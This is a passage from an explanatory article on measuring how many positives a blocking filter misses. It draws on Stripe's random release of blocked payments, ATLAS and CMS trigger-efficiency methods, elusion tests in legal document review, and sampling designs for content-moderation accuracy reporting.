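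Manapat found that the falling release probability made the estimates unstable. Stripe tracked precision and recall over a moving window of 90 days. A payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so both estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

If the draws are independent, the typical error in an estimated number of frauds is the square root of the sum of (1 − p)/p over all the frauds, where p is each fraud's release probability. A fraud with p = 0.05 adds 19 to that sum, and one with p = 0.0001 adds 9,999. For a fixed number of frauds let through, the error is smallest when every fraud has the same release probability, which seems to contradict Manapat's advice.

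His advice still works if the analyst also uses the number of payments in each range of scores, which Stripe knows exactly. Stripe can multiply the share of frauds among the released payments in a range by the total number of payments in that range, instead of adding up weights. When nearly everything in the top range is fraud, a few releases are enough to establish the share. De Waal and Scholtus describe a broader family of such adjustments, which survey statisticians use to make their weights match known totals.

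The teaching example can show the difference if 59,600 of its 100,000 high scorers are near the threshold, the other 40,400 have very high scores, and each group contains 40,000 frauds. Both release rules below let 4,000 frauds through.

| Release rule | Typical error in the estimated 80,000, adding weights | Typical error, scaling within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of both groups | 1,230 | 510 |
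| 9% near the threshold, 1% of the very high scores | 2,090 | 415 |

With plain weights, the score-dependent rule makes the estimate of the current model's recall worse, but it becomes the better rule once the analyst scales within groups. It also gives Stripe more outcomes near the threshold, which Stripe needs if it is considering moving the threshold.

### Why the next year's model was worse

A filter that blocks items also removes them from the data used to train its successor. In Manapat's account, Stripe trained a model at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September and tested it on October's. It left out the last 60 days because cardholders take weeks or months to notice a fraud. The tests went well, and Stripe began to block payments. A year later it repeated the procedure with newer data but the same features and algorithm, and the new model did much worse.

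The 2013 data came from a time when no model was blocking payments. In 2014 the first model was blocking the frauds it recognised, so those payments had no outcomes, and the frauds left in the data were mostly the ones it had missed. A popular explanation for the drop was that fraudsters had adapted. Manapat agrees that fraudsters adapt, but says that this couldn't account for so large a drop.

In the teaching example, that would leave 10,000 frauds for training, all with low scores from the old model, and none of the 80,000 obvious ones that it blocked. A new model trained on this data might do well on the difficult frauds but poorly on the obvious ones, which would come back as soon as the old model stopped blocking them.

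Releasing 5% of the blocked payments returns some obvious frauds to the training data, but too few. They would make up 4,000 of the 14,000 frauds in that data, or 29%, when they are 89% of all fraud. Stripe corrects this in training by giving each released payment a weight of 20, whether or not it proved to be fraudulent, and each payment it would have allowed anyway a weight of 1. It uses the same weights when it tests the new model. Stripe couldn't apply these weights in 2014 because it hadn't released any blocked payments.

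Some of the apparent decline may have come from the test rather than the model. Stripe's 2014 test data had lost its easiest cases, as Cook's wine data had. Manapat says the new model also did badly once it was in use, so it probably was worse. But the drop in test scores doesn't reliably show how much worse.

### Zero-bias, minimum-bias and prescaled triggers

In particle physics, the purest random sample is a zero-bias sample, whose events are chosen regardless of what happens in the collision. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) defines it as a sample collected by triggering on random bunch crossings in which both bunches contain protons.

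At ATLAS, some pairs of bunches are denser than others and produce more collisions, but a random trigger would pick every pair equally often. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* describes a zero-bias trigger that accounts for this difference. When an ordinary trigger detects an energetic electron or photon candidate, the zero-bias trigger records whatever happens exactly one turn of the accelerator later. The same two bunches are crossing again by then, but the collision that set off the ordinary trigger is over. Denser pairs set off the ordinary trigger more often, so the sample includes each pair in proportion to the collisions it produces.

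ATLAS keeps about 10 of these events a second, mainly to study the detector and to add realistic clutter to simulated collisions. There are up to 40 million crossings a second, so it keeps roughly 1 in 4 million. A process that occurred once a second would appear in the zero-bias sample about once every 46 days. The sample is therefore good for measuring common events but nearly useless for measuring how often a trigger misses rare ones.

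A minimum-bias trigger is slightly more selective, requiring only some sign that protons collided, such as a hit in a ring of scintillation counters near the beam. *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2010* describes how collisions were so infrequent when ATLAS started taking data that this trigger could record all of them. As the rate rose, the experiment had to record only a fraction of the events. Because a minimum-bias trigger is itself a filter, its sample lacks collisions that produce no hits in the counters.

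Physicists call this kind of thinning prescaling. A trigger with a prescale of N keeps one in N of the events that pass it, and an analyst gives each of those events a weight of N. The weights account only for events that passed the trigger, so prescaling a strict trigger doesn't help measure what it misses. Those misses can be measured with a prescaled loose trigger, because its sample contains events that the stricter trigger would have rejected.

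*Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis* recommends storing every trigger's raw decision, from before the prescale, with each saved event. This is effectively shadow scoring. If a strict trigger has a prescale of 100, its raw decisions give the analyst 100 times as many accepted events to work with as its prescale let through.

The same paper has a remedy for very large weights, which is to give events from similar runs the same average weight. Suppose 1,000 events passed a trigger in each of two similar runs, with a prescale of 1 in the first and 100 in the second. The experiment has 1,000 events from the first run, each with a weight of 1, and about 10 from the second, each with a weight of 100. The weights add up to 2,000, with an error (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of 318. If the analyst gives all 1,010 events the average weight of 1.98, the total is still 2,000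 but the error falls to 63. This works because protons collide in the same way in both runs. To use it on Stripe's jumping estimates, a fraud team would have to assume that the mix of frauds hadn't changed between periods with different release rates, which is a much less safe assumption.

### ATLAS's enhanced-bias samples

The zero-bias sample has too few interesting events, and the ordinary triggers delete too many others, so ATLAS uses a compromise called enhanced bias. It records an extra 300 events a second for about an hour, or about a million in all. *Resource usage and rate predictions in the ATLAS High Level Trigger* (Martin, 2016) lists the five selections that share those 300 events a second. "First-level rate" is how often the triggers in each group fire in the detector's custom electronics.

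| Selection | First-level rate per second | Events recorded per second |
|---|---|---|
| Random | More than 500,000 | 60 |
| Low | 50,000–500,000 | 60 |
| Medium | 20,000–50,000 | 60 |
| Primary | 100–20,000 | 110 |
| High | Fewer than 100 | 10 |

Rare, energetic events therefore have a much better chance of entering the sample than common ones, just as payments near Stripe's threshold have a better chance of release. An event can qualify under several selections at once, and its selection probability is the chance that at least one of them keeps it:

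p = 1 − (1 − r₁/N₁)(1 − r₂/N₂) … (1 − r₅/N₅),

where r is 1 if the event meets a selection and 0 if it doesn't, and N is that selection's prescale. For example, an event that meets two selections with prescales of 1,000 and 50 has p = 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or about 0.021, and so a weight of about 48. This is the Horvitz–Thompson weight again.

ATLAS could test its weights against known rates, which few other operators can do. For 957 triggers, it used the weighted sample to predict how many events each would accept per second, and compared the predictions with the recorded rates. The predictions had a typical statistical error of 10%, and most differed from the recorded rates by about as much as that error would explain. A few predictions were too low, which *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* attributes partly to the choice of first-level triggers for the sample. The comparison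 directly tests only estimates of what triggers accept, but an error in the weights would probably also affect estimates of what they miss.

The experiment also reruns its trigger software on these events, usually once a week, before putting a new version into service. The sample serves the same purpose as Stripe's log, letting the physicists test a filter before they use it to select live data.

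### Ways to spoil a reserve

The reserve is the share of inputs that the operator picks at random to observe and label. The simplest way to make it unrepresentative is to draw it after another filter has run. Items that the earlier filter removes have a selection probability of zero, so no weighting can correct for their absence. Suppose that lawyers discard all documents from before a certain date, including 500 relevant ones, and then apply the filter in the running example. A reserve drawn from the remaining documents correctly gives the filter's miss rate as 20%, but the whole process has missed 700 of the 1,500 relevant documents, or 47%.

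An early design for ATLAS's samples had this weakness. *Expected Performance of the ATLAS Experiment* (2009) defines the enhanced-bias sample as events that passed at least one of the lowest first-level energy thresholds, so events below all of them had no chance of selection. The later version adds a random selection that gives every crossing of filled bunches some chance, although events selected only that way have very large weights.

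A reserve also fails if people interfere with the random choice. In Stripe's example, suppose analysts review the released payments and cancel half of the frauds before they go through, without recording that they did so. The log still lists a release probability of 5%, but Stripe now sees 2,000 frauds instead of 4,000. It therefore estimates 40,000 caught frauds instead of 80,000, and wrongly puts recall at 0.80 instead of 0.89.

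Using a counter to take every twentieth item is usually harmless, but it isn't quite random. *Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis* finds a small error when an experiment always keeps the last event in each group of N and ignores the incomplete group at the end of a run. Starting the counter at a random position removes this error. Deciding what counts as one item can matter more. Manapat points out that a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so the attempts aren't independent. He recommends making one random decision for the whole checkout session, which also avoids blocking three attempts and then releasing the fourth.

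A team can spoil a reserve without noticing by using it for tuning. If the team tries 20 versions of a filter on the reserve and picks the one with the highest estimated recall, that estimate will partly reflect luck. Suppose that all 20 have a true recall of 80% and that each estimate has an independent error of 2.5 points. The highest estimate will on average be about 85%. In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because the versions are tested on the same data and so share some of their errors. But Stripe can test any number of models on one log, which makes this mistake easy to make. To avoid it, the team can keep part of the reserve out of all training and tuning, and use that part only to measure the version it has chosen.

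### The cost of a bypass

A bypass in physics uses storage and computing time, whereas bypassing a blocking filter can harm people. In the teaching example, Stripe released 4,000 frauds on top of the 10,000 that its model missed, which increased the fraud that got through by 40%. Manapat suggests setting a budget for this additional fraud. For instance, a company's risk team might allow the modellers to incur $10,000 of fraud a month, and the modellers would then choose the release probabilities that teach them the most within that limit.

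The harm grows in proportion to the release probability, but the error shrinks only with its square root. For the bank in the running example, which catches 800 frauds and misses 200, the trade looks like this:

| Release probability | Extra frauds let through | Typical range of the estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 16–28% |
| 5% | 40 | 18–23% |
| 20% | 160 | 19–21% |

If the bank is deciding whether to replace its model, raising the random share from 1% to 5% is probably worth letting through 32 more frauds. Raising it from 5% to 20% lets through another 120 and narrows the range by only about three points, which would rarely change a decision.

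Some released items are harmless, and the benefit of letting them through should be subtracted from the loss caused by the harmful ones. At a 5% release, the bank lets through 40 frauds and 460 legitimate payments that it would otherwise have blocked. If a fraud costs the bank less than 11.5 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, the release saves it money. But then the bank is losing money by blocking these payments at all, and it should raise its threshold. In Stripe's example, four out of five released payments are frauds, so the legitimate ones are much less likely to cover the loss.

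Operators can also limit the damage by excluding the most dangerous items from the bypass. A bank might never release a payment above $500. Its estimate then covers only payments up to that amount, since larger ones have a selection probability of zero. A lender might instead give its randomly approved applicants only small loans, but the results may not apply to larger loans, because borrowers who would repay a small loan might default on a large one.

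## How many items must be labelled when misses are rare

If the operator in the running example sets aside 1% of the traffic, somebody has to label 10,000 items, of which only 10 on average will be positives. Suppose the filter missed 2 of the 10. The estimated miss rate is 20%, which is the true rate, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the operator still can't tell an excellent filter from one that misses half the positives.

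The bank in the previous section did much better with a 1% release, because cardholders reported all 200 of its missed frauds. Without such reports, an operator has to find the misses by reading. Reviewing every flagged item helps a little, by establishing that 800 of them are positives. But if 9,900 random unflagged items include 2 misses, the 95% interval for the total number of misses still runs from about 24 to 722, and the interval for the miss rate runs from 3% to 47%.

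*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) defines an "exact" 95% interval as one produced by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. The textbook approximation, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, doesn't guarantee this. For 2 misses in 10 it gives an interval from −5% to 45%. The standard exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, excludes any miss rate that would make a result at least as extreme as the observed one too unlikely. Its upper limit here is 56% because a filter with that miss rate would miss 2 or fewer of 10 positives only about 2.5% of the time. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) notes that the method is cautious, so its intervals can be wider than necessary.

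### The sample size for a chosen error

Let p be the elusion rate and n the number of unflagged items that the operator labels. The standard error of the estimated elusion rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error,

c = √((1 − p)/(pn)),

and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p)/(p c²).

In the running example p is 200/990,000, so (1 − p)/p is 4,949. A relative standard error of 20% therefore requires 4,949/0.04, or about 124,000 labels. The operator would typically estimate between 160 and 240 misses, and so a miss rate between 17% and 23%.

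When misses are rare, the estimate's relative error depends almost entirely on how many misses the sample contains. A relative standard error of c requires about 1/c² misses, and somebody also has to read the harmless items in the sample to find them.

| Relative standard error | Misses in the sample | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 124,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 495,000 |

The formula overstates the larger sample sizes because it doesn't account for the shrinking number of unlabelled items: once half of a pile is labelled, only the other half is uncertain. With the usual finite population correction, the last two figures fall to about 110,000 and 330,000.

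With a standard error of 20%, about a third of estimates will be more than 20% away from the truth. To be within 20% with a probability of 95%, the operator needs 3.8 times as many labels. Wei and colleagues use this stricter target in their work on content moderation, and calculate that it takes 865 labels if one item in 10 is a violation, but 95,941 if one in 1,000 is.

### When the sample contains no misses

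Small samples from the unflagged pile often contain no misses. With 5,000 labels, the operator in the running example expects to find one miss. About 36% of such samples contain none, which makes the filter look perfect, and 27% contain two or more, which makes the number of misses look at least twice as large as it is. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) gives nearly the same odds for a different problem, in which a model wrongly matches one pair of questions in a million and an analyst checks a million pairs.

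The usual error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the count is zero. The estimate of p is then zero, which makes the error zero too, so the estimate seems to have no uncertainty. Casadei (2013), in *How to measure efficiency*, describes the same problem in particle physics, where the formula gives zero error whether one event out of one passed a selection or 100 out of 100 did. He simulated a trigger whose efficiency reached 100% at high energies. A curve fitted to 10,000 simulated events with these errors put the maximum efficiency at 79%, because the points with zero error had no effect on the fit.

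When a random sample of unflagged items contains no misses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the elusion rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n items contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more, so it satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, that gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 5,000 labels and no misses, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. That allows 594 misses among 990,000 unflagged items. With 800 relevant items caught, recall could therefore be as low as 800/1,394, or 57%.

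| Labels, with no miss found | Upper limit on elusion | Misses still possible | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 | 1.1% | 11,000 | 7% |
| 2,399 | 0.13% | 1,240 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 594 | 57% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 198 | 80% |
| 70,000 | 0.004% | 42 | 95% |

The limit rises quickly if the sample contains misses. The 3 in 3/n becomes 4.7 for one miss, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. An operator who labels 15,000 items in the running example will find about three misses. The resulting recall estimate of 80% is correct, but its lower limit is only 61%.

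Casadei prefers a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the miss rate and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, finding no misses in 5,000 items gives almost the same upper limit, 0.06%. The average rate under the updated belief is 1/5,002, or about 198 misses. This is close to the true 200 only by coincidence, because the data contained no misses and the estimate depends a good deal on the prior.

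All these limits assume that the operator knows there are 800 flagged positives. If reviewers have labelled only a sample of the flagged pile, say 500 items with 40 positives, the number of flagged positives could be under 600. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a lower limit on positives in the flagged pile with an upper limit on misses in the unflagged pile. With no misses in 5,000 unflagged items, their method would guarantee a recall of only about 44%.

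They also calculate how many more labels it takes to test several filters at once. An operator who wants limits that hold for ten filters together has to replace the 3 in the rule of three with 5.3, which means labelling about 77% more items for each filter.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers often finish a computer-assisted search with an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the documents that the software marked as not relevant. In the procedure from Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, the user guide to a review program, the user draws a random sample of the untagged documents that score below the threshold and has an expert read it. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant, and multiplying it by the total number of untagged documents below the threshold estimates how many relevant documents were missed. The user or the opposing parties decide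 what rate is acceptable. If the rate is too high, the guide suggests adding the sampled documents to the training data, rescoring the collection and testing again.

The guide recommends a confidence level of 90% and a margin of error of 5%, which requires a sample of 271 documents by the usual formula. If the items in the running example were documents, about 95% of such samples would contain no misses, and the lawyers would report an elusion rate of zero. Recall could then be as low as 7%, as the table above shows. Even if the software had flagged nothing, about 76% of samples would contain no relevant documents.

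A margin of error of five percentage points is too wide for estimating a small elusion rate, though it is reasonable for an opinion poll, where the answer might be 40% or 60%. Elusion rates of 0.02% and 1% are both well within five points of zero, but in the running example they correspond to recalls of 80% and 7%.

Larger samples have the same problem. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes an "odd fixation" in the profession on 2,399, the sample size that estimates elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of 2%. The number even became part of a stopping rule, which ends a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found. In the running example, finding no misses in a sample of 2,399 documents would guarantee a recall of only 39%.

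Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object to the way vendors describe such samples. They write that "a margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level" just means a random sample of 2,400 documents, and that the true margin for recall is several times larger. The recall estimate depends only on the relevant documents in the sample. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a sample of 2,400 contains about 24 relevant documents, and a recall estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. They conclude that samples of this size may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

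They also object that reviewers often know how the software classified the documents they are judging. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. An elusion test is especially prone to this problem because every document in the sample comes from the "not relevant" pile. Mixing in some flagged documents would at least stop reviewers from guessing how the software classified each one.

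There is still a reasonable case for elusion. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that lawyers may care about how much relevant material is left behind in absolute terms, whereas medical researchers screening studies for a review usually care about recall. American procedural rules also call for weighing the burden of a search against its benefits. At an elusion rate of 0.02%, someone would have to read about 5,000 more documents to find each relevant one, which is a decent argument for stopping. Grossman and Cormack themselves say that even a precise recall figure wouldn't settle whether further review was worthwhile. But elusion is an average over all the remaining documents, and better software might rank them so that the top few thousand contain most of the misses.

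An elusion test can estimate how many relevant documents a search missed, but estimating recall also requires knowing how many it found.

The test is weaker still if the lawyers repeat it until the software passes. Suppose they require a sample of 5,000 with no misses. Software that misses 200 documents passes 36% of the time. If retraining doesn't improve it and the lawyers draw a new sample each time, it has a 74% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that labels used to improve a filter can't also be used to certify it, so each round needs fresh ones. They suggest that anyone who expects several rounds should decide beforehand how to divide the permitted risk of error among them.

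### Stratified sampling

In a uniform sample, nearly all the labels go to items that no filter would flag. If the filter or some other model produces a score, the operator can divide the unflagged items into score ranges, called strata, and sample each one separately. The estimated elusion rate is the average of the rates estimated in the strata, weighted by the number of unflagged items in each.

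For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each stratum's share is proportional to Nσ, where N is the stratum's size and σ is √(p(1 − p)) for its elusion rate p. Strata therefore need more labels if they are large or their elusion rates are close to one half. The operator doesn't know these rates beforehand, so Wei and colleagues use pilot allocation, in which they label a few items in every stratum, estimate each σ from them, and distribute the remaining labels accordingly. If the pilot found no misses in a stratum, the estimated σ would be zero and the stratum would get no more labels. To prevent this, they add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each stratum's pilot sample.

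Suppose the operator in the running example can label 20,000 items, and divides the unflagged items into a top stratum of the 10,000 with the highest scores and a bottom stratum of the other 980,000. The top stratum might contain 150 of the 200 misses if the score is good, but only about 2 if it is useless. The table gives the typical error in the estimate of those 200 misses.

| Labels in the top stratum / in the rest | Good score | Useless score |
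|---|---|---|
| One random sample of the whole pile | 98 | 98 |
| 3,000 / 17,000 | 56 | 106 |
| 10,000 / 10,000 | 70 | 139 |

The 3,000/17,000 split is close to the best one for the good score, and it cuts the error almost in half. Uniform sampling would need about three times as many labels to be as precise. If the operator relies on a useless score, the estimate becomes less precise but still averages 200, because the operator samples at random within each stratum, a human labels each sampled item, and each stratum's result is weighted by the stratum's true size.

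Rare misses make the pilot unreliable. Even with the good score, a pilot of 50 items from the top stratum would contain a miss only about half the time. When it contained none, the two strata would look equally free of misses, and the operator would draw something close to a uniform sample.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on the ten-keyword comment filter described earlier, which had a recall of only 33%. They hid the labels of the unflagged comments and revealed each one only when their procedure sampled it. A language model trained on 100,000 other comments supplied the scores. They aimed to estimate the elusion rate of 4.1% to within 20%, which would place recall between about 29% and 38%. A uniform sample would need about 2,200 labels by their formula. Stratified designs reduced that number by up to half, though the worst saved nothing. Strata with equal numbers of comments worked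 better than strata with equal ranges of scores. Using too many strata wasted labels on the pilots.

Misses occurred at a rate of 4.1%, about 200 times the rate in the running example. When Wei and colleagues made toxic comments rarer by tightening the definition of toxicity, stratified sampling still reduced the number of labels needed, but it required larger pilots, and adding strata didn't help.

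### The European duty to report accuracy

The simulation was meant to show regulators that platforms could afford to measure recall. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Most must report at least once a year, and those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. Wei and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't define "accuracy" or specify which posts to calculate it on. They also note that a preparatory draft of the reporting templates required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate".

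If the running example were a platform, it could describe its error rate as 0.94% of all posts, 0.02% of the posts still visible, or 20% of the violations. All three are true, but the platform would probably prefer not to publish the last. Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall partly on legal grounds. Precision reflects wrongly removed posts, which interfere with freedom of expression, and recall reflects missed posts, which may leave people exposed to discrimination. The cost of labelling also matters legally, because EU law protects the freedom to run a business and a reporting duty has to be proportionate.

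Some platforms already collect much of the necessary data. Facebook, YouTube and Snap were publishing the prevalence of violations when Wei and colleagues wrote, and Facebook said it calculated its figure from a sample of the content people saw. A platform can calculate recall from the share of violations among its visible posts and the number of posts it correctly removed.

In the study of six Reddit forums, Wei and colleagues labelled 400 visible comments from each forum and calculated how many labels an estimate to within 20% would need. Stratification reduced that number by 15% to 42%. For example, it fell from 1,401 to 1,033 in the politics forum and from 7,591 to 5,027 in the legal-advice forum. The reductions were smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because the model that supplied the scores had been trained on a different forum.

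The published intervals for these forums look too narrow. In the legal-advice forum, six of the 400 comments (1.5%) were personal attacks. The paper gives a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75%, which is within 20% of the estimate, but by its own calculation that precision would take about 5,000 labels. An exact interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%. That would put the forum's recall between 70% and 93%, compared with the published 81% to 86%, even assuming that every removal was correct. This doesn't undermine the case that platforms can afford to report recall, but they would need thousands of labels for a forum with few violations.

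### Importance sampling and very large weights

Instead of sorting items into a few strata, an operator can use importance sampling, which gives each item its own chance of selection and weights it by the inverse of that chance, as in the previous section. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, derive the chances that minimise the error. For recall, the chance of selection should be proportional to R√q for an unflagged item and (1 − R)√q for a flagged one, where q is the probability that the item is a positive and R is a first guess at recall. If R is 80%, the operator should give an unflagged item four times the chance of a flagged item with the same q.

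Because of the square root, an item that is 100 times as likely as another to be a positive should have only 10 times its chance of selection. Selecting the unlikely items even less often would give any miss found among them a larger weight.

Nobody knows q, so the operator has to use a model's estimate of it. Yilmaz and colleagues found that models could be overconfident, and replaced each estimate with 0.9q + 0.05, which pulls it towards one half. This worked well in their experiments, but in the running example it would give an item with a 1% probability nearly the same chance of selection as one with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The original formula would make those chances differ by a factor of about 32. Misses this rare would need a much smaller adjustment. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, instead revise the selection chances as labels come in. Their method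 is for problems with as few as one positive per million items, and it had a lower average error than earlier methods on the same number of labels.

All these methods can become unreliable when an item with a tiny chance of selection turns out to be a miss. Suppose the operator labels all 10,000 of the highest-scoring unflagged items and only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. This takes about 11,000 labels and finds all 150 misses in the top stratum. The other 50 misses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the sample, so there is a 95% chance that none does and the estimate is 150. Otherwise, the sample nearly always contains just one of them, which has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to 1,150. Over many repetitions the estimate averages the true total of 200, but each individual estimate is off by at least 50.

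The calculated standard error gives no warning either, because it is zero in the 95% of cases where the sample from the lower stratum contains no misses. The rule of three reflects the uncertainty better, since finding no misses in 980 items is compatible with 3,000 misses among the 980,000 items they came from.

Mussmann and colleagues used a design of this kind, checking every pair of similar-looking questions and a random sample of the other pairs. This is sensible if the random sample is large enough to include a few misses.

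### How far better methods can cut the cost

Stronger assumptions can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *A Lazy Man's Approach to Benchmarking*, Welinder, Welling and Perona assume that the scores of positives follow one standard bell-like curve and those of non-positives another. They fit both curves to the scores of all the items, most of them unlabelled, and estimate recall from the fitted curve for positives. For one pedestrian detector, 10 labels were enough to closely reproduce the precision-recall curve, but the method worked poorly for a classifier of handwritten digits. A filter's misses are the positives with unusually low scores, so the recall estimate depends on the tail of the fitted curve, where there are few positives to check it against.

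Without assumptions of this kind, every sampling scheme needs some minimum number of labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider an audit that tries to establish that a pile of N unflagged items contains fewer than m misses. The audit must reach that conclusion at least 95% of the time when there are no misses, and at most 5% of the time when there are m or more. They prove that any such audit must label at least 0.9 × N/m unflagged items on average when there are no misses. Ruling out 200 or more misses in the running example therefore takes at least about 4,500 labels on average. A uniform sample needs about 14,700, so no scheme could reduce the labelling by more than a factor of about three.

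In the proof, someone hides m misses at random in a pile of N items that had none. The probability that an audit of T items includes any of them is at most mT/N. If it includes none, the labels are the same as they would have been for the clean pile, so the auditor reaches the same conclusion, which is now wrong. Choosing each item based on earlier labels doesn't help, because those labels are all the same until the audit finds a miss.

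The limit applies to guarantees that hold wherever the misses are. Stratified and importance sampling do better only when the scores help predict where the misses are, and the operator finds out whether they do by labelling enough low-scoring items.

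## Calibration with known positives and independent detectors

A random reserve must be large because almost none of its items are positives. The operator in the running example needs only positives to measure recall. With 500 of them, gathered without regard to what the filter flags, the operator could estimate a recall of 80% with a standard error of 1.8 points. A random sample of the traffic would need about 500,000 items to include that many positives.

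A calibration sample is a set of items whose true class the operator knows from a source other than the filter. Its positives can come from a second detector that works differently from the filter, or the operator can create them and insert them into the input. Either way, the operator has to assume that the filter catches these positives at the same rate as other positives.

Particle physicists often have no alternative, because their zero-bias samples contain hardly any of the rare events they study.

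### Reference triggers

Physicists can measure one trigger using events that a different trigger saved. Fermilab LPC's *Measuring trigger efficiencies*, a training exercise for physicists at CMS, uses an electron trigger to measure a trigger on missing energy, an imbalance that suggests a particle escaped undetected. The electron trigger saves an event whether or not the missing-energy trigger accepts it. Suppose the electron trigger saved 10,000 events with a certain amount of missing energy, and the missing-energy trigger accepted 8,000 of them. The missing-energy trigger's efficiency at that energy is 80%, and the 2,000 events it missed are still on disk because the electron trigger saved them.

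The exercise repeats the count in narrow ranges of missing energy to produce a turn-on curve, which shows the efficiency rising with missing energy until it reaches a plateau. Physicists need the whole curve because the events with electrons may have more or less missing energy than the events they want to study. A single average efficiency could then be wrong for the events they want to study, even if the efficiency at each energy were right.

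The best reference trigger is orthogonal to the trigger under test, meaning that the two rely on different parts of the detector. *Trigger efficiencies at BES III* (2010), about a detector at an electron-positron collider in Beijing, uses events selected by the energy they deposit in the calorimeter to test the trigger conditions on particle tracks and flight times, and vice versa. BaBar, a detector in California, had one software trigger based on tracks and another based on the calorimeter. *A New Precise Measurement of the $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ Cross Section* (2026) uses each to check the other and studies the bias from any remaining dependence between them.

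If the reference trigger B isn't independent of the trigger A, the efficiency of A follows from the definition of conditional probability. The chance that an event passes both triggers is P(A|B) × P(B), and also P(B|A) × P(A), so

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) / P(B|A).

For example, suppose both triggers favour energetic events. A accepts 90% of the events that B accepts, B accepts 50% of all the wanted events, and B accepts 60% of those that A accepts. A's efficiency is then 0.9 × 0.5/0.6, or 75%, whereas the simple count would give 90%.

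*Estimating the selection efficiency* (2009) says that real data alone can't supply the ratio P(B)/P(B|A), so physicists have to use simulated events. They usually choose a B loose enough to accept everything A accepts. P(B|A) is then 1, and they only need the simulation to confirm this. But they still have to measure P(B) on a separate sample. Otherwise, they get the efficiency of A only among events that B accepts.

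### Tag-and-probe

Some events contain two particles of the same kind, and physicists can use one to test the trigger on the other. A Z boson, for instance, sometimes decays into two muons. If one of them fires the trigger, the event is recorded. Physicists call that muon the tag and look for a second track that, combined with the tag, gives the known mass of the Z. This second track, the probe, is very probably a muon too, but it didn't have to fire the trigger for the event to be recorded. The share of probes that also fired the trigger is the trigger's efficiency.

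Suppose there are 10,000 such decays and each muon has an 80% chance of firing the trigger.

| Muons that fired | Events | On disk |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,400 | Yes |
| One | 3,200 | Yes |
| Neither | 400 | No |

The saved events contain 19,200 muons, of which 16,000 fired. That ratio, 83%, overestimates the efficiency because the 400 lost events contained only misses. In tag-and-probe, each of the 16,000 muons that fired serves as a tag, and its partner is the probe. Of the 16,000 probes, 12,800 fired, which gives the correct efficiency of 80%. An event in which both muons fired counts twice, with the roles swapped the second time. *Expected Performance of the ATLAS Experiment* describes the same swap for electrons.

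The calculation assumes that the probe is equally likely to fire whether or not the tag does, as *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* states. Suppose that in half of the events both muons have a 95% chance of firing, and in the other half both have a 65% chance. The average is 80%, but tag-and-probe gives 83%, because the events with the 95% chance supply more of the tags. The probes also have energies and directions typical of Z decays, which may not suit another analysis. *Measurement of the charge asymmetry in top quark pair production* (2012) notes that the method leaves out events in which the detector found only one of the two muons.

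The method can also use different particles as tag and probe. Tau leptons often decay into a narrow spray of other particles that is easy to confuse with more common sprays, so CMS uses a muon as the tag. *High-level hadronic tau lepton triggers of the CMS experiment* (2026) describes monitoring triggers that require one muon and one tau candidate, with the same requirements on the tau as the trigger under test. In simulated events, where physicists could also measure that trigger's efficiency directly, the two measurements agreed within their uncertainties.

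### LHCb's TISTOS method

LHCb, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider that specialises in particles containing b quarks, applies this idea to a single trigger. Collisions usually produce these quarks in pairs. One may go into the decay that a physicist wants to study, called the signal, while the other produces particles that can fire the trigger on their own. LHCb therefore sorts the saved events by what would have been enough to fire the trigger:

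- TOS (triggered on signal): the signal alone was enough.
- TIS (triggered independently of signal): something else in the event was enough.
- TISTOS: both were true.

The software sorts events by comparing the detector hits that fired the trigger with the hits that belong to the signal. *A framework and implementation for data-driven trigger efficiency estimation at LHCb* (Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the thresholds for the main tracking detectors. A trigger object is TOS if at least 70% of its hits belong to the signal and TIS if fewer than about 1% do. The method doesn't use objects in between.

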